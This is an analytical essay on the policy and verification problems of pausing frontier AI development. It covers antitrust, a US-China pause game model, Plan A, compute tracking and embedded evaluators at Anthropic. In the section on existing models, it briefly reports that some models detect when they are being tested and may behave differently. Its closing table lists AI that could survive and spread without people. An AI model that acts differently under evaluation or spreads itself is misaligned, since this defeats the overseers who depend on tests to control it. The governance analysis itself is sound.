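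A good purpose may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could reply that they would still compete on price and service while limiting one dangerous activity, but a court might not accept this.

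AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Amodei had published his first essay less than two weeks earlier. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with rivals.

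The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning that it suspected them of trying to protect their position against new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier doubted their sincerity because they were asking for more safety rules and for permission to agree on limits at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

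Some lawyers think a broad exemption is unnecessary. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already offers several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance from the authorities. Sharing test methods or incident reports probably carries a fairly low antitrust risk, but a pause requires companies to promise each other not to train better models, which is much riskier.

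The government could remove this obstacle in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but this would not prevent private suits like the one in September. Congress could exempt a defined type of agreement, which would protect companies from private suits too. It could also require the slowdown by law, so companies would not need an agreement with each other. The AI Futures Project takes this approach, and its simplest option is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

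An antitrust exemption would let companies legally agree on a pause, but it would not give them a reason to keep to it. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty for breaking the agreement, and the government is in the best position to impose one. There would be less reason to suspect the companies of trying to shut out competitors if the exemption covered a single named limit, expired on a set date and required outsiders to check compliance. The broad exemption the companies requested would have left much more to their discretion.

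### Who should set the pace

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require competitors to adopt practices it already follows, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

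Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. In 2023 the company committed to pause, but it withdrew that commitment in 2026, and it could withdraw the 14-day wait just as easily. But Karpf argues against relying on voluntary measures, and Amodei is also asking for laws. They disagree mostly about who should write those laws.

Harsher criticism came in November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 1,000 people, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitments. On the day of the stock market debut, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters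 gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic defends its approach as a "Race to the Top", a strategy described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A leading company can show that careful practices are possible and put pressure on others to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic for a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that advanced AI could be built safely.

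Mowshowitz replies that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, adds that people who think careful engineering can solve the problem have good reason to want Anthropic in the lead, while those who think the problem is much harder than that have much less reason to care which company is ahead.

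A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated Anthropic's reasoning with numbers. If AI turns out well 80% of the time when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a competitor does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The calculation is correct if the percentages are, but every company can make the same argument for itself. If OpenAI and Google also believe they are the careful ones, all three will continue, each thinking it is reducing the risk. An agreement would let them slow down without settling which of them is right.

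Such an agreement could gain only limited time if it covered American companies alone. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, ABC News reports. If the American companies paused for longer than that, Chinese developers who had not agreed to stop could overtake them.

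## Getting rival countries to stop together

A government that holds back its own AI companies may hand the lead to a rival country, which for the United States is China. This objection to a pause assumes that the rival would catch up before the pause had achieved much, and that the two countries could not trust each other enough to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's November 2026 paper, tests both assumptions in a model with one leading country and one follower.

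### How long a leader can stop alone

The follower in this model makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Its speed is:

speed = a + δ × G

Here, a is the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower gains a lot from diffusion when it is far behind and nothing once it has caught up.

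Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For both to be true, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Catching up takes twice as long as the six-month lead because the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. When half the gap is left, the follower moves at only about 60% of its original speed, ignoring any growth in its computing power.

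A leader could therefore stop for up to 12 months without losing first place. If both countries race, the scenario ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A 12-month joint pause lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7% with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one.

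These percentages hold only if the first country to finish developing top-expert AI can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the follower's less careful programme also finishes, and the risk is 94% after the leader's 12-month pause and 79% even after a 24-month joint pause.

Some ways of slowing down alone increase the global risk of catastrophe. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the probability from 80% to 97%, and requiring researchers to use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules make the leader's own AI safer, but they slow the leader mostly in the last months, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up with an equally dangerous model and worse safety research. The objection about falling behind is therefore partly right. A leader has some, but limited, room to stop alone, and domestic rules that look sensible in isolation can waste it.

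### Why time runs out during a joint pause

Suppose both countries stop and the follower secretly starts again. The leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The response window is the time the leader has to find out, which equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement for years, because their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that waits until month 12 needs 8.61 months, and one that waits until month 24 needs 5.74. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, so comparing their best models would not reveal the change.

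The leader can make up for a shorter window by watching more closely, but this costs money. Gan works out how much monitoring the two countries would accept, using invented payoffs. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that two companies face, with one addition: a country that discovers cheating in time can restart, which leaves both with 1.0. The calculation then goes as follows:

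1. A cheat gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country catches it in time, while an honest country gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
2. Inspectors who would uncover cheating at an average rate of m times a month catch it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−m × w). This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383.
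3. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556.
4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.
5. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

The table shows how the cost of monitoring reduces the benefit of the agreement. For the agreement to be worthwhile, the value in the last column has to stay above 1.0, which is what each country would get by racing.

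| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it.

Cooperation lasts much longer when monitoring is cheaper. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, and after that the planned restart comes before a cheat could catch up. If it costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement never starts. Delays in restarting also shorten cooperation. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 14.8, and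 if it needs two, to 10.9.

The two countries can also agree to match each other's safety research and let inspectors check it. In the simulation, this removes about a third of the risk that remains under a 36-month joint pause. Gan applies the same reduction to the game, lowering the assumed risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperating then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A country that distrusts its rival's safety standards would presumably want this term anyway.

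A 32% chance of detection is a low standard. It is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Catching nine cheats in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which by Gan's numbers neither country would pay for even on the first day.

### What the result depends on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and for control over AI. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it holds in every case Gan tries that has a window at all.

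Similarity between the countries is the biggest obstacle to an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half the standard amount, but not at the full cost. The result also depends on who expects to win a race. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control over AI instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

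Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. The follower gains nothing by cheating if all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, but Gan's assumption is right if a short lead is enough to disable the other side's computers or weapons.

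An agreement of this kind works best when governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but not so much that they would let a cheater win. The game uses milder risks than the rest of the paper. With the scenario's own figures, an early race is so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join in. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable at once, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

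### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the best-known scenario for a joint pause. *AI 2040* calls the scenario Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and keep developing AI under joint supervision. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030. The group also considered Plan S, a complete and permanent pause, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* favors a treaty under which research on aligning and controlling AI continues.

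*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* describes a regime in which neither country has to trust the other's claims. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, training would happen only in audited clusters, and researchers would work in the open. According to the plan, the regime would track 98.5% of chips, and the technology to verify compliance would take one or two years to develop.

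Gan presents the response window as a test that Plan A must pass but doesn't say whether it does. Plan A fails if the paper's figures are taken at face value, because the pause lasts 60 months and cooperation breaks down in month 18.9, or in month 25.5 with matched safety research. But Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins much later, when AI reaches the level of top experts. Gan also assumes that the cheater keeps using the same share of its country's computing power as before the pause, which Plan A is designed to prevent.

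Gan's equations can be applied to a country that cheats using only the untracked 1.5%. Suppose the two countries have equal computing power, and the cheating country is six months behind, learns nothing more from its rival, and puts every hidden chip into research. If its hidden stock doubled every six months, it would need about 17 months to catch up from the first day of the pause. The time needed would fall below Gan's critical window after about 21 months, and to less than one month by the end of the five years. If the hidden stock never grew, catching up would take about 29 months whenever the country began, and Plan A would pass comfortably. Plan A's success therefore depends more on preventing secret chip production than on finding every hidden chip.

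The plan has two weaknesses. Open research would help the trailing country catch up before the pause begins, and once the two are level, any secret progress would immediately put the cheating country ahead. The plan also assumes that untraceable computing will remain impractical for ten years, but if that period starts with the 2029 agreement, it ends in 2039, a year before the restart. However, the two countries would already have spent six years inspecting each other, which could make monitoring much cheaper than in a pause that began without that experience.

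Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is not exactly against growth but that "you need to avoid the risks involved" to benefit from it. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have criticised Plan A and dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A also needs a treaty within about three years, but the two governments have only just begun to talk.

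### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, before President Trump returned to office, the United States and China reached an agreement about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggests building on that agreement. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Stanford's DigiChina project consulted American and other specialists, who were less sure that the new channels were promising (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

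The White House announced two results of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council published nearly the same text with "AI" in place of "SI". Both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions slowing down.

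The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) suggests that a chatbot's error made the hotline urgent. It recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation cancelled. Two days after CNN's story, American and Chinese negotiators spent eight hours discussing trade and AI in New York. Neither government has connected these events, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the story, so the link is a guess based on the dates.

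The hotline was still only an idea that month. Huxiu's commentator notes that the governments had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and that China did not want one side to define this alone. They had also kept American controls on chip exports off the agenda. The commentator describes the hotline as a way to handle accidents, not to limit competition. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

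Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead, which he described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

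#### What each government says about slowing down

Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to pause AI development. In September Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

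China's position is further from a pause than it sounds. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new dialogue meant that China had adopted the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). A China Economic Net commentary, republished by Qianlong as *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed the dialogue as a way to prevent misuse and misjudgement, but complained that technological barriers hold back both countries' AI industries. It called for safer development and fewer restrictions, but did not call for development to slow down.

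In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposes a modest next step, in which the United States and China would discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A joint pause that begins or ends with a test result would need shared tests, though the tests alone would not stop anybody. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

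### Holding the lead or refusing to race

Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Gan's model supports part of this. If the leader protects its methods well enough to halve their spread to the follower, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12, so the leader can pause for longer and the probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, adds only 1.3 months.

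But a lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to work on safety. In Gan's full-speed race, the leader stays ahead throughout and the probability of catastrophe is still 80%. The leader's AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points, and the follower's for 13. Someone who accepts roughly these figures should worry more about what the leading country builds than about who comes second. The opposite view is reasonable for someone who thinks that AI is fairly easy to control and that the main danger is what an authoritarian government would do with it.

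Chip controls may also lose their effect. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, points out in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. Bessent himself said that China had ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, it will depend less on diffusion. In Gan's analysis, a follower catches up with a halted leader faster when more of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

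In 2025, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against racing and in favor of cooperation, enforcement and deterrence. Stopping together could benefit both countries. In Gan's game, each gets 2.5 if both stop and 1.0 if both race, and a government gains nothing from winning the race if it then loses control of the AI. Both stopping is a stable outcome of the game, but so is both racing, because neither country wants to be the only one to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, as Gan notes, that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

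Amir thinks a joint pause fails even earlier, because each country would have to hold back merely hoping that its rival was doing the same. He recommends agreements that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. This is close to what Trump and Xi have agreed. Such measures could prevent an accidental war, but they don't limit what models either country trains. Amir rules out anything stronger because inspectors cannot examine an AI model as they would a nuclear reactor. That is true of a file of weights, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which fill buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories.

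## Checking that the work has stopped

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check because they need so many chips. Research on better algorithms often needs only a few chips, and a finished model is a file that its owner can copy. Inspectors can therefore verify some kinds of pause much better than others.

### Large training runs

To check that nobody is training a large model, inspectors have to locate the chips and then find out what the chips are being used for. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so governments could register each new chip as it leaves the factory. Barnett thinks this would be much easier than tracing chips already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. However, smuggled chips leave no formal records, governments may refuse to open military sites, and a government that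 expects a ban might stockpile chips.

Governments can already use satellite images, electricity infrastructure and purchase records to help locate an undeclared data centre. But these sources cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, since both use a lot of power.

Checking that the work has stopped requires access to the site. Auditors could review the owner's records, and software could estimate what type of work the chips are doing from their power draw and memory use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares this software to the tools that cloud companies offer for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Barnett writes that methods for monitoring chips must still get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and must be able to withstand attacks by a state. If rival governments don't trust the monitoring, they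 can switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that they are off. That would be convincing, but people could no longer use existing models on those chips.

#### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", combines three points of intervention:

- Technical: chips contain limits on how much computation they perform or how many of them can work together.
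- Traceability: authorities track chipmaking equipment, register the chips that factories produce, record who holds them, and check the identity of anyone renting a lot of computing power.
- Regulatory: governments control exports and production, and give the other measures legal force.

The proposal compares this system to taxation, in which the law defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it in advance, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Its technical methods differ a great deal in how soon they could be ready:

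| Method | How it works | Development time, as estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations until its owner gets a new licence | Less than a year | People can tamper with the simplest version |
| Fixed sets | Limits on networking keep chips from forming a large cluster | Less than a year | Developers are learning to train models across poorly connected chips |
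| Tamper-proof FLOP caps | A sealed supervisor processor counts operations and halts a run at the limit | Several years | Developers might divide a large run into smaller ones |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt new weights, so that only approved chips can run the model | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse the model |

Offline licensing comes closest to a pause button. If an authority stopped issuing licences, chips would stop working once they had used up their allowance, even without an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features it can activate later in a similar way.

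A supervisor processor would give inspectors better evidence. Each chip would attach a receipt to its results showing how much computation they took, and an auditor could add up the receipts behind a finished model. But this requires new chips or modifications to existing ones. The methods that could be ready soonest are also the easiest to defeat. Fixed sets have already become less useful, because DeepMind researchers have trained models to similar performance with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips.

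### How big a facility inspectors must find

The Compute Pause Button proposal mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. Suppose a developer wants to exceed it with Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that the training run achieves 40% of that rate and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

1. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take one chip 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds.
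2. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so the run needs 9,500 chips for one month, or any other combination with the same product.
3. To finish in three months, the developer needs about 3,200 chips, which use 4.4 megawatts.

The table gives other combinations, and the same figures for the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Length of the run | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Power | Chips for 10²⁴ FLOP | Power |
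|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9,500 | 13 MW | 950 | 1.3 MW |
| 3 months | 3,200 | 4.4 MW | 320 | 0.44 MW |
| 6 months | 1,600 | 2.2 MW | 160 | 0.22 MW |
| 12 months | 790 | 1.1 MW | 79 | 0.11 MW |

A facility using 4.4 megawatts consumes about as much electricity as 3,600 American homes. Inspectors could find it, but they would need other evidence to single it out, because many ordinary factories and data centres use as much. The smallest facility in the table has 79 chips, which would fit in a room. This helps explain why the draft treaty makes owners declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

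Even a small gap in the register could matter. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a joint pause, would leave 1.5% of chips untracked. That is 15,000 chips for every million H100s in the world, enough to complete the 10²⁵ run in 19 days.

The facility needed also gets smaller as algorithms improve. Barnett cites yearly gains of threefold to sixtyfold. After a year at the lower rate, a developer could train an equally capable model in three months with about 1,060 chips, and at the higher rate with about 53. Inspecting data centres will therefore not work for long unless algorithm research slows too.

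### Research on better algorithms

Small experiments are almost impossible to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

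In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. They fall into four groups:

- Eight are aimed at secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and search warrants.
- Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as AI companies that still serve existing models. Inspectors could work there full-time, and AI systems could screen the company's code for forbidden research.
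- Five check what known chips are doing.
- Three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading.

Five of the 28 are not strictly checks. For instance, world leaders could announce that taking part in secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

#### What governments could use now

Scher considers whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements by employees easy to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets inspectors interview staff. For the signed statements, at least five employees from different parts of a company would regularly declare that it was doing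 no forbidden research. This scheme is cheap but would not stop anyone who cheats competently.

The checks on chips need much more development. One of the most useful would be a review of the code for every training run on monitored chips, to find methods that nobody had published before the ban. If a secret group discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, the review could catch the group when it tried to run the algorithm on a large monitored cluster. Screening a company's code with AI is closer to existing practice, since programmers already use such tools to find bugs. Inspectors would still have to know that the AI had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

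#### Which checks intrude too far

Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, but does not say which ones go too far. Lie detectors look hardest to defend, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff. Other proposals would confine some researchers to secure rooms without personal devices and use sting operations to try to recruit people into fake secret projects. Such measures might be justified against people already under suspicion, but a treaty that applied them to every AI researcher would treat thousands of innocent people as suspects.

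A ban could work fairly well without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. Scher calls this figure speculative, and it also depends on people doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs chips but hardly any staff, so fewer people could report it.

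### Models that already exist

Inspectors cannot confirm that a developer has deleted a dangerous model. One reason, Barnett explains, is that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves unfinished versions.

Inspectors would have to check how people use chips instead. They could screen what users ask and what models answer, or allow chips to run only approved models. AI companies already screen for some forbidden uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything. Limiting chips to approved models would resemble copy protection on digital media, which has a poor record. Both methods would also have to cover nearly every cluster, because a model needs only a few chips to run.

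Outside testers could also check whether a model has improved in ways its developer cannot explain, since such improvements might come from forbidden training or research. But some models can now detect when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. A surprising result would therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants embedded evaluators, with employee-like access, to report incidents, assess both the models and how companies train them, and check that companies keep their safety commitments. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

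His precedent is banking, where government examiners work inside the largest American banks and can demand records and require changes. Scher gives another example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Being present during development matters because tests just before release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do this work itself. Someone who saw only finished models would learn of a forbidden training run only after it had ended.

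#### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

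METR had already been studying Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the test scores.

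The access revealed something the public could not have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under 2 times and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a pause depended on such a threshold, someone outside the company would need to be able to judge whether a model had crossed it.

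#### What outsiders still cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to slow the field down, but the removal means readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

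In November, a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn confidential, but they report it to an authority that can act on it. METR can only publish, and no authority receives what Anthropic removes. Anthropic could let METR give the full report to a government body bound to secrecy, which would fix this without helping Anthropic's competitors.

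Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the Anthropic study, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Despite these ties, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic let the evaluators in voluntarily and can ask them to leave.

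Other companies have given less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in early 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and presented them as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds them narrower than the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

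Evaluators could be very useful for checking whether a known company has stopped a known activity. But even with full access to one company, they would learn nothing about its competitors, a secret government project or a stolen copy of the company's weights. A pause among several companies therefore needs evaluators with similar access to all of them.

### How long checking will remain possible

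In August 2026 Barnett described fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rated how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and spread without people |
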